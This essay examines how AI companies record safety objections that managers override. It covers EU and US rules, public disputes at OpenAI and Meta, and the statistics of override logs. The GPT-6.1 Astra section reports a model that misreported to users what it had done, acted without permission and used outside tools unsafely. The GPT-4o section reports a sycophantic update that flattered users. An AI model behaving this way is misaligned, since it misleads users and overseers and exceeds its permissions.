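Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. An override of the SAG would presumably be a key decision. Signatories must keep their model documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, which is long enough for a reader to learn how most disputes turned out. Under the Code, companies should let staff challenge decisions about risk, remind them each year of the whistleblower policy, and not retaliate against those who take information about serious risks to the authorities. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It generally requires companies with 50 or more workers to acknowledge an internal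 report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must describe and justify any redactions to these documents and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require them to record disagreements.

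SB 53 mainly protects the person who objects and does less to ensure that the decision is recorded. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so the evaluator would qualify. Her employer may not retaliate against her for reporting, internally or to the authorities, what she reasonably believes is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least quarterly, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

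Of the American procedures described here, this one comes closest to guaranteeing the objector an answer. But the evaluator would have to word her concern carefully, because "the tests are too short" is a claim about missing evidence and may not count as a specific danger. Her case would be stronger if the company's published framework promised longer tests, since failing to follow the framework would violate the act.

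New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act does not create an internal channel like California's, so an objector in New York would have to rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower law.

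Regulators and legislators can ask about earlier warnings, but they may not get a full answer. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about three security incidents in 2026, the office of US Representative Casar listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk of such an incident. A company that kept its records of objections in one place could look this up.

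Voluntary agreements may eventually give more outsiders access to company files. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and proposes that legislation require evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. It also reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators with this access could find the Tuesday message even if the release log omitted it, provided that somebody had kept it.

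### What each rule puts on paper

| Rule | What the company records | Who writes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, advice on a model | Reports to the SAG, its decision and its reasoning | Staff and the SAG | Leadership; employees can request a summary |
| OpenAI, acceptance of risk | Why the risk is acceptable and when that might change | Not specified | The AI Office, for models under EU law |
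| OpenAI, major deployment | Reasoning for the decision | Not specified | The public, with possible redactions |
| Anthropic, internal feedback | Criticism of the draft Risk Report | Staff | Chief executive and RSO, then the board and Trust |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | Evidence, safeguards, remaining risk and reasons for going ahead | Internal experts; chief executive and RSO approve | At least 200 employees in full; the public with redactions |
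| Anthropic, noncompliance report | The report and the findings | The reporter and the investigators | The chosen recipient; the board through quarterly updates |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasons for proceeding and how the company decided; key decisions | The company | The AI Office |
| SB 53, publication | Safety framework and transparency reports | The company | The public |
| SB 53, internal channel | Employees' disclosures and the company's responses | The employee and the company | The employee monthly; officers and directors quarterly |
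| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and incident reports | The company | The public and the state |

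## What do the known cases at AI companies show?

Outsiders can't read the reports that reach OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the staff feedback that reaches Anthropic's board. They learn of a dispute only if the company admits it, a court releases documents or an employee talks to a journalist. Five disputes, four at OpenAI and one at Meta, have become public in enough detail to examine. None of the five has a public record containing the objection, the decision and the reasons as people wrote them at the time.

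### Testers who thought something felt off

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. It explained the mistake later that week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

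OpenAI had run automated tests on the update, asked experienced staff to talk to the model (it called these sessions "vibe checks"), and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those comments alone, but decided to launch it. It now describes this decision as "the wrong call".

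The testers' comments barely qualify as a safety objection. The testers had not identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A procedure that required a clear rationale, like NASA's Formal Dissent, would probably have excluded their comments. Yet their unease was the best warning OpenAI had, because none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

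The evidence in favour of launching was also weaker than it looked. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers. Its user trials relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users could do well in them without being ready to launch. If somebody had written "users in the trial liked it" as the reason for overriding the testers, a colleague might have noticed the overlap before the launch.

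OpenAI is unusually frank here about why it went ahead. But it attributes the decision to "we", so readers can't tell who made it, how many testers had doubts, or whether anyone wrote the doubts down. The company also wrote the account after the update had failed, so it's unclear whether the decision-makers carefully weighed the testers' impressions against the ratings in April or recognized the choice only in hindsight.

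OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. To check whether it has kept that promise, outsiders would need to see what testers said before later launches.

### A debate about calling the police

The Tumbler Ridge case concerns a user rather than a release. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but the company only banned the account. On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and then five students and a staff member at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. After the ban she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered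 only after the attack.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the internal debate that month. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered contacting the authorities, and the police confirmed the company had approached them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026)). The company said the conversations had not met its threshold for a report, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

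The coverage doesn't make clear whether anyone overrode an objection. Fortune (2026), summarising the Journal's reporting, writes that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police and decided against it. The Decoder also describes a discussion among about a dozen employees, but writes that management made the decision. In Fortune's version, the group may have reached a conclusion that some of its members disliked, while in The Decoder's it is possible that an executive rejected the group's advice.

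People who were present at the shooting made a more specific allegation in 30 complaints filed on 2 September 2026. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a complaint that attributes the decision to the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone in his chain of command, and alleges that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

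Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. An entry from June 2025 naming the decision-maker and the reason would largely settle this, and if Kwon is right, OpenAI would benefit from it more than anyone.

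British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September, and its attorney general said that the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province also alleges that leaders overruled safety staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, this claim comes from whistleblowers who had spoken to the Journal. Because the lawsuit and the Journal's report share these sources, they should count as one piece of evidence rather than as independent support for the families' allegation.

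OpenAI has also lost an attempt to keep the chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The logs could help outsiders judge whether the conversations met the company's threshold, which is what an independent reviewer of the decision would ask. They would not show what the employees recommended or who rejected it. Altman's April apology for not alerting the police does not make clear whether the threshold was wrong or staff misapplied it.

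### Meeting notes at Meta

Outsiders can read some of what Meta employees wrote at the time. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, is suing the company over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram. His office obtained internal documents through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. The filing containing them became public on 26 January 2026, IBTimes UK reports in *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

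Meta's safety staff repeatedly raised concerns about offering companion chatbots for romantic and sexual scenarios, according to Storyboard18's summary of Reuters' reporting on the documents. Nick Clegg, a former head of global policy at Meta, warned that sexual conversations could become the main way teenagers used the chatbots and that the public would react badly.

According to a summary of a 20 February 2024 meeting, quoted by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH, Mark Zuckerberg believed Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. The following month, a Meta employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for a way for parents to turn its chatbots off. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes the employee as adding that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision".

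Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, as Storyboard18 notes in *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*. The message about parental controls is therefore one employee's account of what managers said Zuckerberg had decided. The managers may have reported his decision accurately or used his name to end an argument. The phrase "Mark decision" names an authority without giving a reason. The meeting summary does include a principle, "choice and non-censorship", that somebody could dispute.

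Meta accuses the attorney general of cherry-picking. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that even the selected documents include Zuckerberg's instructions that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create romantic characters who are under 18. If Stone is right, Zuckerberg accepted some of the restrictions safety staff wanted and rejected others. A headline about overruled experts does not convey that. But the instructions don't address the complaint about parental controls.

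Meta later paused teenagers' access to its AI companions worldwide while it developed a version with parental controls, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Romance AI Companions Can Talk to Minors About Sex*. Staff had asked for such controls in 2024. The pause suggests that the controls were feasible. It does not prove that Meta had come to agree with its staff, because it followed criticism from lawmakers and child-safety groups.

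### Advisers who opposed an adult mode

OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. Its council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight outside researchers and experts, reportedly opposed the plan unanimously. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, the council objected that users might become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly gain access. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", citing suicides among people who had grown attached to the chatbot.

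OpenAI could test the objection about minors. At one point, its age-detection system was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so that error rate could have given as many as 12 million of them access, though not all would have looked for erotica. A decision-maker who wanted to override this objection could have named an error rate low enough to launch. The coverage doesn't indicate whether anyone at OpenAI did.

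OpenAI kept working on adult mode despite the advice, then postponed the launch while insisting that the feature was still coming. In late March 2026 it halted the project indefinitely. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company said it did so to study the long-term effects of intimate conversations with AI, on which hard data were lacking.

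That reason is close to the council's worry about dependence, but the company may have had others. Newser also describes the project as one of several "side quests" that OpenAI had shelved, which sounds more like a change of business priorities. An auditor who closed the file in early March would have recorded an override. One who closed it in April might have recorded that the advisers won or that the company lost interest, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

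OpenAI has published the names and professional backgrounds of the council's members, so once the Journal reported that all of them opposed the plan, anyone could look up the objectors. Only the author of the phrase about a suicide coach remained unidentified.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had first reported the decision earlier that day. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing and that the company decided to concentrate on making future models safer.

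Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These are much better reasons than OpenAI's testers could give in April 2025, because the researchers had measured the behaviour and could compare it with an earlier model's. Later readers can also use the comparison as a standard for judging the next release.

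The public account doesn't show how hard the researchers had to argue. They may have persuaded a reluctant executive, or everyone may have agreed once they saw the test results. If nobody wanted to launch, the case shows that OpenAI will act on a bad test result, but little about how it treats an employee who disagrees with management. Since the company never released the model, nobody can check the decision against what users would have experienced.

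OpenAI itself had announced an earlier act of restraint. In August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that a model called Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and was therefore expanding its tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). A company has good reasons to publicise such a decision, since doing so makes the company look responsible and the model sound powerful, but it has less reason to add that some of its staff wanted a longer delay, if any did.

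### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026 Axios reported much wider unease at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees complained that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

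This is good evidence that staff were worried, but it does not show that anyone overrode them. The employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety in the future, and the models had not been released. The sources do not describe a particular objection that a named person considered and rejected. The two dozen sources, some of whom were outside the companies, also may not know how many employees agree with them.

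In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a fair point, and it means an employee who successfully opposes a public release may still be overruled about letting colleagues use the model, a decision that attracts far less attention.

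Some employees object in public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported much of what Coxon had said, but added that he believed the company was trying its best (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Unlike the anonymous accounts, their posts are signed, dated and in their own words. But Coxon was rejecting the companies' whole course, so there is no single decision to compare his objection with.

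### How the disputes became public

| Dispute | Who decided | Staff's writing from the time that the public has seen | How it came out | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | "We" | One quoted word | Company review | A week after launch |
| Tumbler Ridge account | Disputed | None from the internal debate | Leak, then lawsuits | Eight months after staff discussed it |
| Meta's companion chatbots | Zuckerberg, according to colleagues | Extracts from a meeting summary and messages | Lawsuit | Almost two years after the meeting |
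| Adult mode | Nobody named | None | Leak | Before any launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody named | None | Press report and company interview | Before the planned launch |

A company that reviews its own mistake has access to everything and can explain reasons that nobody else knows, but it also chooses when to do so. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and had not drawn attention to it, and it published its review after the sycophancy had become obvious. The review mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but doesn't discuss whether testers had doubts about the others, so readers can't tell whether testers have a vague feeling that something is off mainly before bad launches or before every launch.

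Companies are under little pressure to publish such reviews regularly. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September 2026 that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Ball wanted one and said that other developers also lacked one.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents it would never have chosen to publish, which is how the public came to read "Mark decision". But lawsuits are slow and require somebody with a legal claim, usually because people have been harmed. Lawyers file the documents that help their side, and journalists quote the most striking lines. Meta may be right that the full set of documents would give a different impression, but outsiders can't check. A complaint filed at the start of a case is even weaker evidence, because the plaintiffs write it before seeing the company's files. The allegations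 about Lehane are at that stage.

Leaks are faster than lawsuits. The reporting on adult mode appeared while OpenAI could still change its plans, whereas a lawsuit about a past injury comes too late for that. But leaks depend on employees or advisers who are willing to risk their positions, and people who lost an argument have more reason to call a journalist than people who think the company got it right. Managers may have had a good reason for the override that the source never heard, or that the company can't give without revealing confidential information about a user or a security weakness.

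The number of cases at each company is also a poor guide to how it treats dissent. OpenAI accounts for four of the five disputes, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind for none. OpenAI may overrule its staff more often, but it also has a very popular product, many journalists covering it and former employees who talk to them. OpenAI published one of the four accounts itself, and a company that had kept quiet about its testers' objections would have one fewer case.

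The kinds of harm are unrepresentative too. Except for GPT-6.1 Astra, the disputes concern violence, sex, children or emotional dependence, which produce identifiable victims and news stories. The GPT-4o update, the Tumbler Ridge referral and adult mode would probably have fallen outside OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers only much larger disasters. An objection about catastrophic risk does have to go through the formal procedures, but it is unlikely to surface in court. If a company releases a model that slightly raises the chance of an engineered pandemic, and no pandemic follows, nobody has an injury to sue over.

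The same is true of most objections that staff win. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because OpenAI cancelled a major launch weeks beforehand. When a researcher persuades a manager to run one more test or fix a fault before release, there is nothing for journalists to report or plaintiffs to sue over. In the invented case from the beginning, the evaluator lost her argument and the release log omitted it. If the model then works well for customers, the company has no failure to review, and she has little reason to call a newspaper about a danger that never materialised, so her message from Tuesday stays in the release manager's inbox until somebody deletes it.

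## What can be inferred from the number of recorded overrides?

A company that records 12 overrides in a year may treat safety objections much worse than one that records 18. Four quantities determine the count:

*recorded overrides = concerns × share voiced × share of those overridden × share of those recorded*

Suppose that employees have 100 safety concerns in a year at company A and another 100 at company B.

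| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 100 | 100 |
| Voiced | 80 (80% of concerns) | 30 (30% of concerns) |
| Overridden | 20 (25% of those voiced) | 24 (80% of those voiced) |
| Recorded as overrides | 18 (90% of overrides) | 12 (50% of overrides) |

B has the lower count because its employees voice fewer of their concerns and its log omits half of the overrides. Its managers override four out of five objections, and 70 concerns never reach them. A journalist who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that B listens to its staff more. A third company could also record 12 overrides if its staff voiced all 100 concerns and its managers overrode 12 and logged all of them.

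Outsiders can rarely measure these shares for objections, but US government auditors have measured something similar for injuries to hospital patients. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether hospitals had captured injuries that the auditors had already found among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the 266 injuries were missing from the hospitals' own reporting systems, and that the auditors couldn't tell whether the hospitals had captured another 16%. The most common explanation was that staff did not consider the event to be harm. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals had captured 94 injuries and were supposed to report 15 of them to the government,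 but reported only five. A regulator who relied on those reports would have known about five of the 266 injuries.

The auditors could at least find the missing injuries independently. Nobody can independently find a worry that an evaluator kept to herself, so a company would have to ask its staff, and their answers might be inaccurate. The National Academies reviewed a survey that asked airline pilots how many safety events they had experienced and how much they had flown. Many answers to both questions were implausible. For example, some pilots reported 300 to 650 flights in 60 days.

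### Recording the objections that succeed

The override rate is easier to recover. Suppose A and B also record the objections that managers uphold, and each company records the same share of these as it does of overrides. A's log then contains 18 overrides and 54 upheld objections (90% of 60), and B's contains 12 overrides and 3 upheld objections (half of 6). The override rates calculated from the logs are 25% and 80%, which are correct even though B's log is missing half of its cases. B's log still omits the 70 concerns that its employees never voiced.

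This works only if the chance of recording an objection doesn't depend on what happened to it. If B records all six upheld objections but only six of its 24 overrides, its log will show an override rate of 50%. This is *selection bias*, in which the result being measured affects which cases enter the data. The size of the error is easy to calculate:

*recorded odds of an override = true odds × (share of overrides recorded ÷ share of upheld objections recorded)*

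B overrides four objections for every one it upholds, but it is a quarter as likely to record an override as an upheld objection, so its log contains equal numbers of each. If B recorded only two of its overrides, its log would match A's 25%.

An auditor can test for this bias by sampling objections from another source, such as the messages evaluators sent to release managers. If the log contains nearly all the upheld objections in the sample but few of the overridden ones, the override rate calculated from the log is lower than the true rate.

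Surveys of objectors can have the same bias. In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 employees who had filed a differing professional opinion (DPO) and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, and eight said they had been treated fairly. But the agency did not survey anyone who had filed a DPO and then left, and people who felt badly treated were probably more likely to leave.

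### Overrides that end in harm

Suppose a company makes 1,000 release decisions. It overrides an objection in 200 of them, and four of those end in harm. Nobody objects to the other 800, and four of those also end in harm. The harm rate is 2% after an overridden objection and 0.5% when nobody objected, so the objections are informative. Yet 98% of the overrides do no visible harm, and a manager could cite that figure as proof that the objectors were nearly always wrong.

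Both figures are correct. The fourfold difference is a reason to look harder at a release when somebody objects. Whether to stop every such release depends on how much worse the harm would be than the loss of a harmless release, because the company would have had to cancel 196 harmless releases to prevent four harmful ones. Cancelling that many would be sensible to prevent an epidemic but absurd to prevent an embarrassing chatbot.

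Four harmful decisions in each group is also weak evidence. If the objections had been unrelated to harm, each of the eight harmful decisions would have had a one in five chance of being an override, and there would have been about a 6% chance that at least four of them were.

The comparison probably understates how informative objections are in general. Managers presumably uphold the most convincing objections, so the 200 overrides exclude them. The 800 "unopposed" decisions will also include some that worried an employee who said nothing, which raises the harm rate in that group. At a company as quiet as B, these silent concerns could hide much of the difference. The comparison may also overstate how much objections add to what managers already know. If staff mostly object to the largest models, and large models cause more harm, managers could have predicted the extra risk from size alone.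 An auditor should therefore compare similar releases where there are enough of them.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Most companies will have far fewer than 200 overrides, and perhaps no harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the rule of three for surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. If the complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

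For 60 overrides without harm, the limit is 3/60, or 5%. If the true risk were 5% per override, all 60 would pass without harm only about one time in 20, so a higher risk is hard to reconcile with the record. The record is still compatible with a lower risk, such as the 2% rate from the example above, at which 60 overrides would all pass without harm about 30% of the time.

This limit is almost no help in judging the risk of rare disasters. To bring it down to one in 1,000, a company would need 3,000 overrides without harm, which would take 150 years at A's rate of 20 a year. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and equally risky, and that somebody would have noticed any harm. But 60 overrides about one model are closer to one case than to 60 independent ones, and some harms take years to appear.

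The 5% is an upper limit, so a company that used it as its best estimate would make the opposite mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends combining the count with everything else that is known. For an AI release, that might include test results and failures that monitoring caught before they hurt anyone.

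### Reviewers who know how it ended

When an override does end in harm, reviewers may judge it too severely. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students were also told that one of the outcomes had occurred, though for most of them this was false.

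In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, those who were told nothing gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%. Their beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed the British had won considered the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" much more relevant. Similarly, an evaluator's message about short tests could stand out after a model has failed in a long session, even though the release manager received it among dozens of others.

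Telling students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome barely helped, and their answers were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A reviewer does roughly the same thing when she asks what a manager should have expected.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful attempt from 2021 with 890 participants and failed attempts from 2024 and 2025. Hindsight bias may therefore be less general than people often assume.

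The evidence is firmer for *outcome bias*, which means rating a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the odds were known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told 20 students about a doctor who performed a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect. The bias appeared even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

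Experts also let outcomes affect how they judge decisions. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The same effect may influence reviewers when a company asks them whether its overrides were appropriate, as the hospital studies did. The anaesthetists relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, so written criteria might reduce the effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

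The bias seems weaker when the care is clearly good. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 doctors, most of them in emergency medicine, rated care in four cases and gave lower ratings after a bad outcome in three of them. The exception was a headache case that the researchers had designed as an example of excellent care, and few disputed releases will be that clear.

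Reviewers should judge an override on what the decision-maker knew, or could have found out, at the time. Judging by results would teach managers that luck matters more than care. It would approve 196 of the 200 overrides in the example above, including any that a manager made without reading the objection, and condemn the other four, including any that were reasonable bets.

Outcomes still help to estimate risk across many similar decisions, as in the comparison of 2% with 0.5%. Baron and Hershey also accept them as evidence about a single decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. If the log entry is only "Approved", the reviewer has little other evidence.

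Even a full record may not protect a reviewer from hindsight bias. Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Rubin quotes, tested whether researchers who register their plans in advance are less prone to hindsight bias about their results, and found no support that they are. An assessment would be more reliable if the reviewer made it before learning the outcome, but this is impossible after a famous disaster.

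### When the count becomes a target

Suppose B's chief executive promises to halve the number of recorded overrides, from 12 to six. The company could do this by building safer models, so that fewer concerns arise, or managers could uphold more objections. It would be much easier to record only six of the 24 overrides and file the rest as "feedback", which would meet the target without changing any decisions. Managers could also make objecting so unpleasant that fewer people did it.

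A target for the override rate is just as easy to meet. If B's staff filed 24 trivial objections, such as requests to correct typos in a safety report, and managers upheld all of them, the rate would fall from 80% to 44%. Upholding more objections isn't necessarily an improvement, since some overrides are right.

The closest real example may be England's hospital regulator, which looks at how many safety incidents each hospital reports. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns et al., 2015) analysed 5.9 million reports from ten years. In the hospital-level data for 2011, reporting rates had no significant relationship with death rates or patient satisfaction. They were slightly lower where staff said the hospital punished people involved in incidents, and higher where staff said it encouraged reporting. These correlations were weak, but they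 suggest that a regulator that rewarded low reporting rates would to some extent reward hospitals for punishing staff. The paper advises against using reporting rates to assess safety.

In companies, more reports may even be a good sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the internal whistleblowing systems of more than 900 public companies (summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A one standard deviation increase in the use of these systems was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. They think the reports help managers deal with problems early. Well-run companies may instead have both more reports and fewer lawsuits, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that many reports mean many problems.

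### Patterns that carry information

Repeated objections to the same thing can be informative even when the total number is not. In the example of 1,000 decisions, somebody had objected before half of the harmful ones (four of eight) but before only about 20% of the harmless ones (196 of 992). An objection therefore multiplied the odds of harm by about 2.5. If a second objection were equally informative and independent of the first, it would raise the chance of harm from 2% to about 5%. Independence is essential because five evaluators who formed their view together provide little more evidence than one.

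A reader can see such repetition only if the record identifies the issue. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) shows that DPOs rose from four in 2016 to 11 in 2017. Those 11 might concern separate problems, or several might concern the same one. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, at least some of the staff's objections around that time concerned the broken emergency generator at one plant, Palo Verde in Arizona.

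According to Nuclear News, the agency's 2026 rules prevent it from spending new resources on an issue it has already addressed. This saves time when a colleague merely repeats an old argument. But a second person who independently reaches the same conclusion adds evidence, as does an engineer who returns with new data. The agency could record that someone had raised the issue again without reopening the case. Before the Challenger accident, one NASA manager waived the same launch constraint for six flights in a row, which should have worried anyone who saw the waivers together.

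If most of a company's objections arrive in the two days before a release, the schedule may be leaving too little time for tests, or the test results may only come in then. An auditor could separate the two explanations by checking how long each objector had had the results, and whether managers override a larger share of late objections than of similar early ones. If they do, the deadline is probably influencing their decisions.

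Clusters at one site or team can be easier to spot. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) counts safety allegations, including anonymous ones, from current and former workers at each American nuclear plant. Saint Lucie in Florida had four in 2023, 21 in 2024 and three in 2025. One dispute or one persistent employee could account for such a jump, so it is a reason to read the allegations but does not by itself show that the plant became less safe.

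Unmet conditions are probably the most useful pattern, because a reader can check them without deciding who was right or waiting for a disaster. If a manager releases a model on condition that a team adds monitoring within two weeks, anyone with access can check after two weeks whether the monitoring exists. A modest number of cases is enough to show a problem. Sixty overrides without harm are still consistent with a risk of harm of up to 5%, but if a company has met only 20 of 40 such conditions, it very likely breaks between a third and two-thirds of its promises. Those promises were often the reason for going ahead, as they were for the doctors who chose "will monitor".

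A sudden fall in objections can mean that the work has become safer or that people have stopped speaking up. It can also happen by chance. A company that averages two objections a year will have none in about one year out of seven, whereas one that averages ten a quarter will almost never drop to two by chance. Objections can also fall because there is less work. Allegations at the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia fell from 29 in 2022 to five in 2024, but construction ended during that time and many of the workers left. The NRC's table doesn't include headcounts, so a reader can't calculate the number of allegations per worker.

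Regulators sometimes check directly whether workers are reluctant to raise safety concerns. The NRC (2026) sent the nuclear company Holtec a "chilling effect letter" after an inspection found this reluctance, known as a chilled work environment.

The NRC's own staff also seem to be filing fewer formal objections. They filed 26 in 2016 and 27 in 2017, counting both DPOs and non-concurrences (objections to drafts), but by 2026 the agency said it usually received about ten a year or fewer. That fall is too large to be chance, but the totals don't show whether staff are settling more disagreements informally, have less to object to, or expect less from the procedure. In a letter of 18 September 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), members of Congress questioning the agency's rewriting of its safety rules asked for the non-concurrences themselves.

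## Does keeping a record discourage people from objecting?

A written record can protect an objector. When the evaluator in the invented case writes to the release manager on Tuesday, she gains proof that she raised the problem before the release, so he can't later say nobody warned him. If the company also requires him to answer, she knows somebody will read her message. People who expect their managers to ignore them have little reason to speak, so a guaranteed answer might lead them to raise concerns they would otherwise keep to themselves.

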